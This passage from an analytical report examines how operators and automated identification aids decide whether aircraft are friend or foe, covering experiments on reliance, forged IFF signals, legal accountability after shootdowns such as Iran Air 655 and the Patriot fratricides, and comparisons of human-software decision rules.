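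Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) needed a way to tell whether participants relied on this aid too much or too little. A simple count of mistakes can't show this, because someone who uses the aid perfectly will still make some. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells enemies from friends from how readily the person fires. Both measures come from the hit rate, the share of enemies the person shoots, and the false-alarm rate, the share of friends the person shoots:

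sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who shoots 95 percent of enemies and 5 percent of friends has a sensitivity of about 3.3 and a bias of zero. If that person still shoots 95 percent of enemies but starts shooting 20 percent of friends, sensitivity falls to about 2.5 and bias becomes about −0.4, where a negative value means a lean towards firing.

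The best response bias depends on what the aid has reported. Before firing at a figure marked "unknown", a soldier should want what he or she sees to favour "enemy" by at least this ratio:

(chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

The table gives this ratio for an illustrative case where half of all figures are friends, half are enemies, and enemies never send a friendly reply.

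| Friends whose reply fails | "Unknown" figures that are friends | Ratio needed if both mistakes are equally bad | Ratio needed if shooting a friend is five times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 17 percent | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| All of them | 50 percent | 1 | 5 |

A ratio of 0.2 means the soldier should fire unless the figure's appearance is more than five times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. At 2.5, the soldier should fire only if the appearance is more than 2.5 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands calculated the best bias for their conditions and compared it with how participants behaved. A participant who fired at "unknown" figures more readily than was best was treating the missing reply as stronger evidence than it was.

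Participants estimated the aid's reliability poorly when they weren't told what it was. They tended to trust the aid if they believed it was reliable, and to rely on it if they trusted it, but their beliefs about its reliability were only weakly related to how much they relied on it. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is good evidence that some misuse of such aids comes from not knowing the error rate, which training or a better display could correct.

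How an aid's reliability is displayed matters because soldiers have little time to recall a number from a briefing. In a later experiment, Neyedli and colleagues compared ways of showing it on screen. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when the reliability appeared as a graphic that degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identity reading than when it showed the two separately.

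But a display can show a device's reliability only if someone knows it. The percentage of people marked "unknown" who are enemies depends on the device and on how many friends and civilians are nearby, so a percentage measured on a test range may be wrong in a town. On USS Gettysburg, it would have had to change whenever the IFF failed, and again as friendly aircraft landed.

Other kinds of help have been less successful. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to adjust people's trust in an automated aid did not make their use of it more accurate or add to the benefit of making the aid more transparent. Telling people how often an aid is right may be more useful than telling them that they trust it too much.

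Expectation may also affect how people identify others without an aid. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. Before some rounds, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. The warning did not significantly improve their recognition of enemies, but they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. The effect was marginal and the sample was small, but the result is consistent with the Vincennes case, in which the crew had heard warnings of an attack.

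### Whether people combine evidence correctly

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 published experiments from many fields. People with AI help did better than people without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. These results suggest that an operator who can see the object and also has the software's advice may be less accurate than the better of the two alone, although in principle the combination should be more accurate.

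When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to beat either alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as identification does. These results are averages over very different tasks, so a navy can't use them to predict how well its own operators would do with a particular classifier.

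In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions helped with some cases and hurt with others, and did not improve accuracy on average.

The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same image. An air-defence operator could make the same mistakes. If two pieces of evidence are independent, the operator should multiply them:

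combined odds = starting odds × operator's evidence × software's evidence

Suppose a track is equally likely to be a missile or an aircraft before any evidence is considered. The operator's evidence favours a missile by 4 to 1, and independent evidence from the software favours an aircraft by 9 to 1. The combined odds of a missile are then 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. An operator who underweights the software's evidence, treating it as only 3 to 1, will put the chance of a missile at 57 percent and may fire.

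Suppose the software also favours a missile by 4 to 1. If its evidence is independent of the operator's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or a 94 percent chance. But if the operator and the software are both relying on the same missing IFF reply, the software adds no new evidence and the chance stays at 80 percent. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, because the missing reply had already contributed to the missile label.

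An operator can therefore trust software too little when it disagrees and too much when it agrees, so a general instruction to trust it more or less will fix one mistake and worsen the other. Showing the operator which evidence the software used would be more useful. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless the radiologists' mistakes could be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The radiologists had the image in front of them and were not under attack, so it is uncertain whether missile crews would make these mistakes to the same degree.

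### When the aid itself has false information

The aid's errors in the aircraft experiments were random, whereas someone who forges a signal chooses which object to disguise and when. None of the experiments described so far gave the aid a forged signal. The closest is one in which the aid showed friendly forces in places they had already left.

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested two aids with people playing foot soldiers in a simulated environment. The aids were a rifle-mounted IFF device, which showed a blue light for a friend, and a blue-force tracker, a hand-held map showing the positions of friendly soldiers. In the first experiment, 24 participants worked with each aid and without either. Both aids increased the share of enemies they shot and reduced the share of friends they shot,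 and the two did not differ in overall effectiveness. But participants leaned towards holding fire with the IFF device and towards firing with the tracker.

A second experiment, also with 24 participants, added a 10-second delay to the tracker. A friend walking at 1.5 metres a second would be 15 metres from his marker by the time it appeared, so a participant could see a figure where the map showed nobody. Participants still shot about as many enemies, but they shot significantly more friends, whether or not the experimenters had told them about the delay.

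This seems to conflict with the finding that telling people an aid's reliability improves how they use it. One possible explanation is that the two warnings require different responses. Someone who knows that one friend in five fails to reply can be slower to fire at an "unknown", but someone using a map they know is 10 seconds old has to work out where each friend has gone. A warning that satellite positions may be false is more like the warning about the map's age, since the operator doesn't know which position is wrong or by how much. The comparison is tentative, because the experiments used different aids and tasks.

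The delay resembles satellite-navigation spoofing, in which a genuine friend appears in the wrong place, more than it resembles a forged identity. A delayed marker leaves a friend unlabelled and so leads to false alarms, whereas an enemy who forges a friendly reply is trying to cause a miss. People who have learned to hold fire when the blue light comes on might be very easy to deceive with a forged reply, and they would have less reason to doubt the aid the better it had worked before.

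An operator facing a good forgery may have no visible sign that the advice is wrong. The harder rounds of the aircraft experiment come closer to that situation, because a hidden feature could prevent participants from checking the advice. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left those rounds out of their accuracy analysis, since someone who cannot check the advice has not been careless in following it. The cadets' advantage in spotting bad advice might therefore disappear against a good forgery.

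An experiment on forged signals would need an aid that is nearly always right, a few enemies that send a valid friendly reply, and a separate source, such as a radar track, that participants could take extra time to consult. It would need to measure how often participants consulted that source before they had any reason to suspect the reply. It would also have to count how many real friends participants shot after learning that replies could be forged, since a forger benefits if operators stop believing genuine signals.

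## Who was held responsible, and what the law requires

Participants in these experiments lost nothing when they misidentified an aircraft. After a real shootdown, someone may have to pay compensation, face discipline or defend a lawsuit. These consequences can affect later decisions, because a captain who expects punishment only for holding fire has a reason to shoot when in doubt.

### Flight 655 and the officers of Vincennes

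Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million for this and other claims, including $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed. The agreement allotted $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The American government expressed deep regret but made the payment *ex gratia*, meaning it admitted no legal liability.

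Relatives also sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against them. Congress allows people to sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not over combat in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies. It reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire on, even when they fire by mistake. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the design of Aegis had contributed to the deaths.

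Defense Secretary Carlucci disciplined nobody and rejected a proposal to censure the officer who had advised Captain Rogers on air defence. The Navy later gave Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

The captain of USS Stark fared worse. He had not fired at the Iraqi aircraft whose missiles killed 37 of his crew in 1987, and the Navy relieved him of command and reprimanded him. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. The Navy instead treated the captain who had not fired more harshly than the one who had. Two cases are too few to establish a policy, but an officer who compared them could have concluded that firing was safer for his career.

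### The F/A-18 pilot's widow and Raytheon

Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but it blamed operators for the loss of Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18. It is unclear whether the Army disciplined any of them.

White's widow, Akiko White, sued Raytheon. A suit against the Army was unlikely to succeed because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1950 that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from military service. According to *White v. Raytheon Company* (Stearns, 2008), she alleged negligent design and manufacture, breach of warranty and gross negligence. She claimed that Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft alarmingly often and that Raytheon knew this before her husband's death.

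Raytheon first argued that a court could not review the Army's decision to use Patriot in Iraq. The judge rejected this argument in December 2007, and both sides began gathering evidence. The widow wanted to question three current or former Army officers said to have first-hand knowledge of the shootdown. But in September 2008 the Secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. He wanted to protect details of Patriot's IFF and classification software and the battery's rules of engagement.

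Raytheon had two main defences. One was the government contractor defence, which protects a manufacturer from claims about a design if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Raytheon said the Army had known the limits of Patriot's target identification and had accepted them. It also argued that the Army's own conduct had broken the chain of causation, citing the tactical director's failure to check the target, an untried arrangement of batteries, and the decision not to restrict the airspace.

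Stearns dismissed the case in December 2008 because he saw no practical way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets. He accepted that the family could make out a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to require an answer, from public information alone. Because of the dismissal, no court decided whether the software, the operators or the Army's planning had caused White's death.

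The same privilege has protected the makers of a defence system that allegedly failed to stop the attack on Stark. Judge Winter upheld the dismissal of a suit against them because secrecy kept the claimant from offering enough evidence to establish a case. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), heard in the US District Court for the Central District of California, Hughes raised state secrets and two other defences after a missile it made killed US Marines. The families alleged a manufacturing defect. Such a claim ought to be easier to separate from battlefield decisions than one about classification software, but the court dismissed it too.

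### The captain of USS Gettysburg

The Navy's investigators faulted the captain of Gettysburg for firing and the admiral in charge of the strike group for not stopping the second shot. The consequences for the admiral and the others are unknown. Task & Purpose reports that a senior Navy official confirmed unspecified "accountability actions" but said he felt no obligation to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, who commanded USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told the website that the public and lawmakers needed to know who had been held accountable.

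| Case | Operators | Commanders | Manufacturer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | No discipline | No discipline | Protected from the families' suit | Paid Iran without admitting liability |
| Tornado, 2003 | Cleared of negligence | No published finding against a named commander | No published penalty | Britain and the US paid for changes to equipment and procedures |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Blamed by Central Command, discipline unclear | Tactical director blamed by Raytheon, discipline unclear | Suit dismissed before trial | No damages from the lawsuit |
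| F/A-18F, 2024 | Unpublished "accountability actions" | Published finding against the captain | No published penalty | Lost the jet and paid to correct Aegis |

No court made an operator, a commander or a manufacturer pay in any of the four incidents. The families of the Iranians on flight 655 received money because their government had a claim to pursue, while White's family had no foreign government to pursue one for them.

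### What the treaties require before an attack

Treaty rules on verifying targets exist mainly to protect civilians, so a force does not break them merely by mistakenly shooting down its own or an allied jet. Of the four cases, the rules are relevant only to flight 655.

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, which would include an airliner. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

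These articles do not apply in full to a ship that fires at an aircraft over the sea. Article 49 limits this part of the Protocol mainly to attacks that may affect civilians on land. For other operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, and the older customary law of naval and air warfare also applies. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a customary duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. In 2023 the Pentagon told commanders, in a revised law-of-war manual, to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

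States also disagree on how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. That qualification could matter a great deal in air defence, because a crew that misidentifies an aircraft usually believes it is about to be attacked.

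Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and not to endanger the people on board if it intercepts one. States adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007. It leaves a state's rights under the United Nations Charter intact, including self-defence. The article took effect only in October 1998, ten years after the loss of Iran Air flight 655, although many lawyers regard it as a statement of existing law. Its text contains no exception for an honest mistake about what the aircraft is. Whether such a mistake excuses the state is disputed, and the International Court of Justice never decided the question because Iran and the United States settled their case in 1996.

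### What is feasible when a signal may be forged

Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The duty therefore grows with the time and equipment available. The crew of the Vincennes could check the altitude readout even during a gunfight, but they could not call the control tower at Bandar Abbas because the ship had no connection to it. Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, and a commander who has weeks before sending a ship into a busy air corridor can do much more to obtain current flight information than the crew can in seven minutes.

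A crew that knows a signal can be forged should look for evidence the forger does not control, such as a radar measurement of height or a report from another ship's radar. Interrogating the same transponder again adds little, as does reading the label from a classifier that took its answer from that transponder. If the crew has an independent source and time to consult it but does not, it would be hard to argue that they did everything feasible.

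A civil signal is not evidence of an enemy just because it can be forged. More than a thousand airline flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, or about 52,000 a year. If, hypothetically, an attacker had posed as an airliner once a month, about one civil signal in 4,300 would have been false. An aircraft flying towards a warship during a battle deserves more suspicion than the average flight, but the crew would still need strong additional evidence to conclude that an attack was probable.

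The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt. A crew that makes every feasible check and is still deceived by a good forgery has met its duty under Article 57, even if civilians die. The forger's legal duties are therefore important too.

### When a false identity is lawful

The law of war permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law requires one side to protect the other, while intending to betray that belief. The article gives pretending to be a civilian as an example.

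The law treats a forged friendly reply differently from a forged civil reply, even if the same transmitter sends both. An operator who sees a friendly military reply holds fire to avoid killing a comrade, not because the law protects the sender. The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), written by experts convened by Harvard, lists false military codes among lawful ruses, as long as they don't imitate a distress signal or protected code. Article 39 forbids using an enemy's emblems and uniforms during an attack. A lawyer could argue that an electronic identity is a modern emblem, but that is not the usual reading.

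| False signal | Usual legal treatment |
|---|---|
| An attacking aircraft forges a friendly military reply | Lawful ruse |
| A military aircraft sends an airliner's code to get close and attack | Perfidy if it kills, injures or captures anyone |
| A military aircraft sends the signals reserved for medical aircraft | Prohibited even without an attack |
| A warship broadcasts a merchant ship's AIS identity | Less settled: custom lets a warship sail under a false flag but not attack under one |
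| A tanker broadcasts a scrapped ship's number to avoid sanctions | A matter for sanctions and shipping law, not perfidy |

The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law by naval lawyers, is stricter about aircraft than about ships. It forbids military aircraft to feign civilian status at any time. On that view, an Iranian fighter that sent a civil code near American ships, as their crews believed some did, broke the rule even if it never attacked. The law of perfidy does not cover sending a false position for someone else's warship in peacetime, as happened with HMS Defender in 2021, because nobody used the deception to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

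Under Article 51, each side must keep taking precautions even if the enemy breaks the rules, including by perfidy. If a fighter disguised as an airliner attacks a ship, the fighter's commander is responsible for perfidy, but the ship's captain must still try to verify the next civil aircraft. The disguise makes that check harder and puts every genuine airliner at greater risk, which is a large part of the reason perfidy is prohibited.

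### The American directive on human judgement

These duties fall on people and states, and a classifier cannot bear them. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how far a weapon may act without a person. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

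The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. New ones generally need approval from senior officials, but some are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode is close to what that exemption describes. The directive also calls for testing against adversaries who adapt, which for a classifier ought to include testing with forged signals.

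Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. The word "appropriate" can cover both a remote pilot who studies a target for an hour and a Patriot crew with ten seconds. That flexibility is useful for missile defence, but it gives investigators little of a standard for assessing a crew's judgement.

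The directive's wording quoted here may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023.

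In the argument over the revision, CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the sequence of software and people from finding a target to striking it. An identification classifier that only labels tracks could then fall under the weapons policy even if a person fires. Just Security thinks the existing definitions should be tightened, not replaced. The Tornado case gives some support to the broader definition, because a person launched the missile but the software supplied nearly all of the crew's reasons for doing so.

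Other American guidance is moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and says that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing only current practice.

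### The UN talks of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed one at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. They agreed instead that a group of government experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

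The convention decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

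*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, considers the outcome a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The wording permits a treaty but gives every opponent a veto over one, so it supports both views.

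For identification software, the text's content may matter as much as its legal force. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft under which states would "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. That duty would apply to a system like Patriot even when a person approves each shot. The November decision does not settle whether the duty will be kept.

### Does responsibility disappear?

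The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) he argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, so if it does harm, perhaps nobody deserves the blame.

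Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three parties that might be blamed after an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have disclosed that the machine could choose wrongly, and they do not control its choices. The commander ordered its use but could not foresee the particular attack. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

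The shootdowns are a poor test of this argument because none of them is known to have involved a classifier that learned in the field. Operational tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications before the war, so this type of error was predictable. If the Army and Raytheon knew that the software sometimes labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, they did not need to predict which flight would be misidentified to be answerable for the risk. White's family did face a gap in accountability, but secrecy and immunity from suit created it, and could have done so even if the weapon had been fully predictable.

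Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, offers a different explanation in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the machinery that had limited what they could see and do.

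Raytheon's argument about the tactical director fits this description well. The company argued that the director's failure to check the target could relieve the manufacturer of liability even if its software had misidentified the aircraft. If John Hawley is right that the director meant only to make the launchers ready, Raytheon blamed a person who had not intended to fire. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* instead lists AI as the main cause of the same death, but a program assigned that category, so the listing is no better as a finding of fault than Raytheon's brief.

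Elish's argument fits the other cases less well, and it explains who gets blamed better than who gets punished. Investigators and newspapers blamed Vincennes's crew, who had entered the wrong label, but the crew was not punished. Gettysburg's captain received the harshest published finding of the four cases, for a failure that also involved faulty IFF equipment across the fleet. Yet he had the authority to fire or wait, unlike an operator who barely controls the system.

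Other writers reply that responsibility still exists when it is divided among several people. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argues that commanders and civilian leaders remain answerable for the conditions under which they let a weapon act, and developers for what they build. In Iraq, this would mean asking who left the classification criteria so broad, who sent out a battery without its communications equipment, and who certified crews with so little training. The British Board and the Defense Science Board identified most of these failures, but neither attributed them to named people who then faced consequences.

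The reply is therefore convincing about who could have been held responsible, but much weaker as a description of what happened. It is also hard to apply in practice, because when dozens of officials each contribute a little, an investigator may find no one whose share seems large enough to punish, while the captain or operator who made the last decision is much easier to name.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states be required to compensate victims of serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove that a particular person was at fault. The payment for flight 655 was similar, but it took almost eight years and the United States admitted no liability. White's family would need a broader scheme, because the law of war does not treat a mistaken attack on one's own pilot as a violation.

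## Comparing the rules for who decides

Investigators assign blame after a shootdown, but someone chose long beforehand whether the software or the operator would prevail. Five rules cover most of the possible choices:

- The software decides, and its classification takes effect whatever the operator thinks.
- The operator decides, and the software only advises.
- The software acts unless the operator vetoes it in time.
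- The operator starts every shot, and the software can block it.
- The software acts when it is confident and hands the other cases to the operator.

One weapon can work under several of these rules. Kahn and colleagues describe one Aegis setting in which the crew labels each track by hand, and another in which the system fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it. Airliners also differ: an Airbus refuses commands that would damage the aircraft or make it lose control, while a Boeing lets the pilot insist on them. Both have good safety records, which suggests that either rule can work if the maker applies it consistently and pilots train for it.

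The comparisons here use illustrative error rates, not measurements of any real system or crew. The software mistakes 5 percent of friends for enemies and misses 5 percent of enemies. For the operator, both rates are 10 percent. Out of every 1,000 tracks, 100 are hostile.

### When both must agree

Under a two-key rule, nobody fires unless the software and the operator both call the track hostile. If their mistakes are independent, they both misjudge the same friend in only 0.5 percent of cases:

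5 percent × 10 percent = 0.5 percent

Out of 900 friendly tracks, the two-key rule would wrongly condemn four or five, the software alone 45, and the operator alone 90.

If the software and the operator rely on the same corrupted signal, they can both be wrong in up to 5 percent of cases. At that limit, the operator agrees with the software every time it misidentifies a friend, so requiring the operator's agreement prevents none of these errors. The loss of the Tornado came close to this.

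The price of the second key is more misses, since an enemy gets through if either the software or the operator fails to recognise it. With independent mistakes, that happens in 14.5 percent of cases:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 percent

Compared with the software alone, the two-key rule spares about 40 friends in every 1,000 tracks and lets through nine or ten more enemies. It is the better choice unless a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. The second key is most valuable where enemies are rare. If only 10 tracks in 1,000 were hostile, the software alone would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm.

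A veto and a software block both work like a two-key rule as long as the operator has time to judge. If time runs out, a system with a veto fires, while a system that waits for the operator to start the shot does not. If the operator judges only half the tracks in time, the system with a veto produces false alarms on 2.75 percent of friends and misses 9.75 percent of enemies. If the operator never has time, it performs the same as the software alone.

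A veto also fails if the people who hold it do not understand what they are vetoing. Boeing added software to help keep the 737 Max stable, and pilots could override it. But Boeing had not explained the change well, and Kahn and colleagues report that, in two crashes that killed 346 people, pilots did not respond as the company had assumed.

Some designs build a second approval into the system's structure. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026), a design for coordinating drones and ground vehicles, releases a mission only if sensors have confirmed a threat and a supervisor has authorised a response. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) ties each authorisation to a particular threat and puts the last safeguard outside the digital system. That safeguard would make it harder for someone who has corrupted the software to start an attack, but it offers less protection if the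 supervisor has seen the same false signal as the software.

### What a friendly reply is worth

Software can block fire more selectively by stopping only shots at tracks that send a valid friendly reply. How much protection it should give such a track depends on how often enemies forge replies. Let *g* be the share of hostile tracks that send a valid reply. If 10 percent of tracks are hostile and 98 percent of friends reply validly, then after a valid reply:

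chance that the track is hostile = (0.10 × *g*) ÷ (0.10 × *g* + 0.90 × 0.98)

| Enemies that forge a valid reply | Chance of a hostile if it was 10 percent before the reply | If it was 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 5 | 2.2 percent | 17 percent |
| All of them | 10 percent | 51 percent |

Even if one enemy in five forges a reply, only about one in 45 tracks that reply is hostile. Firing at such a track would make sense only if sparing an enemy were more than 44 times as bad as shooting a friend. The right-hand column covers a track that already looks suspicious, perhaps because it came from an enemy airfield. If enemies often forge replies, a reply from that track leaves real doubt about whether it is friendly.

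The average also doesn't show which enemies the block protects. Of the 100 enemies among 1,000 tracks, 20 would send a forged reply, and the software would protect all of them. These could be the enemies that matter most, because a force with a few sets of captured equipment would save them for an important attack.

Suppose the operator's mistakes are unrelated to transponder failures. The operator misjudges 10 percent of friends, but only 2 percent of those have no valid reply to stop the shot, so false alarms fall to 0.2 percent. Misses rise from 10 percent to 10.1 percent if one enemy in 1,000 forges a reply, and to 28 percent if one in five does. Letting a valid reply stop the shot produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the full two-key rule until about one enemy in 20 forges a reply. The reply must also reach the ship or battery, which may not have happened on USS Gettysburg.

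### The five rules side by side

Handing over uncertain cases needs a further assumption about the software's confidence. Suppose it is confident about 80 percent of tracks and wrong about 1 percent of those, but would be wrong about 21 percent of the rest. That averages 5 percent, as before. If the operator judges the uncertain tracks instead and is wrong about 10 percent of them, the overall error rate is:

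(0.8 × 1 percent) + (0.2 × 10 percent) = 2.8 percent

This is probably too favourable, because tracks that are hard for software may be hard for people too. If the operator also misjudged 21 percent of the uncertain tracks, handing them over would gain nothing.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Time needed | Forgery that would exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 5 percent | 5 percent | Seconds or less | Any false signal the classifier accepts |
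| Operator decides | 10 percent | 10 percent | Enough to look and judge | A familiar identity, such as an airliner's code sent on an airline route |
| Operator can veto | 0.5 percent with time to judge, 5 percent without | 14.5 percent with time to judge, 5 percent without | Little to fire, but more for a real veto | False tracks that leave the operator no time to stop a wrong shot |
| Software blocks fire at a valid friendly reply | 0.2 percent | 10.1 percent if forgery is rare, 28 percent if one enemy in five forges | The operator's time plus a brief query | A forged friendly reply |
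| Software hands over uncertain cases | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent | Seconds if confident, the operator's time if not | A forgery good enough to make the software confident |

The error rates in the table assume that nobody is forging signals, except in the row for the friendly reply. Under that assumption, handing over uncertain cases produces the fewest misses of the five rules and fewer false alarms than either the software or the operator alone.

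### Handing over the uncertain cases

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training a model that either answers a case itself or passes it to a particular expert. The model learns which cases that expert handles well, so it need not hand over every difficult one.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested handover in an experiment where members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. An AI model also rated how likely each statement was to be true. Its ratings were calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true.

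Let *x* be the AI's rating and *V*(*x*) the share of answers that people get right when they see that rating. Someone who simply follows the AI is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The software should therefore decide alone when:

the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* is greater than *V*(*x*)

At a rating of 50 percent, the AI is no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62 percent of the time. They did worse than the AI when its rating was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to automate those confident cases and give people the ones in between. A second experiment, with 2,000 new participants, tested it:

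| Who judged the statements | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's ratings | 68.9 percent |
| People who saw the AI's ratings | 72.3 percent |
| The AI alone | 73.3 percent |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its ratings | 74.7 percent |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its ratings | 74.9 percent |

Most of the gain came from dividing the cases well. Showing people the AI's rating on the cases they received added almost nothing.

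The gain also shrinks as software improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing the original model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Sol and letting it search the web. The share of statements handed to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

This is good evidence that dividing work by confidence can make sense, though fact-checkers who spend 45 seconds on a statement are a weak guide to how missile crews decide. The experiment also gave every mistake equal weight. An air-defence system would need separate confidence thresholds for "friend" and "hostile", because acting on each label risks a different mistake.

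### Why a good forgery defeats this rule

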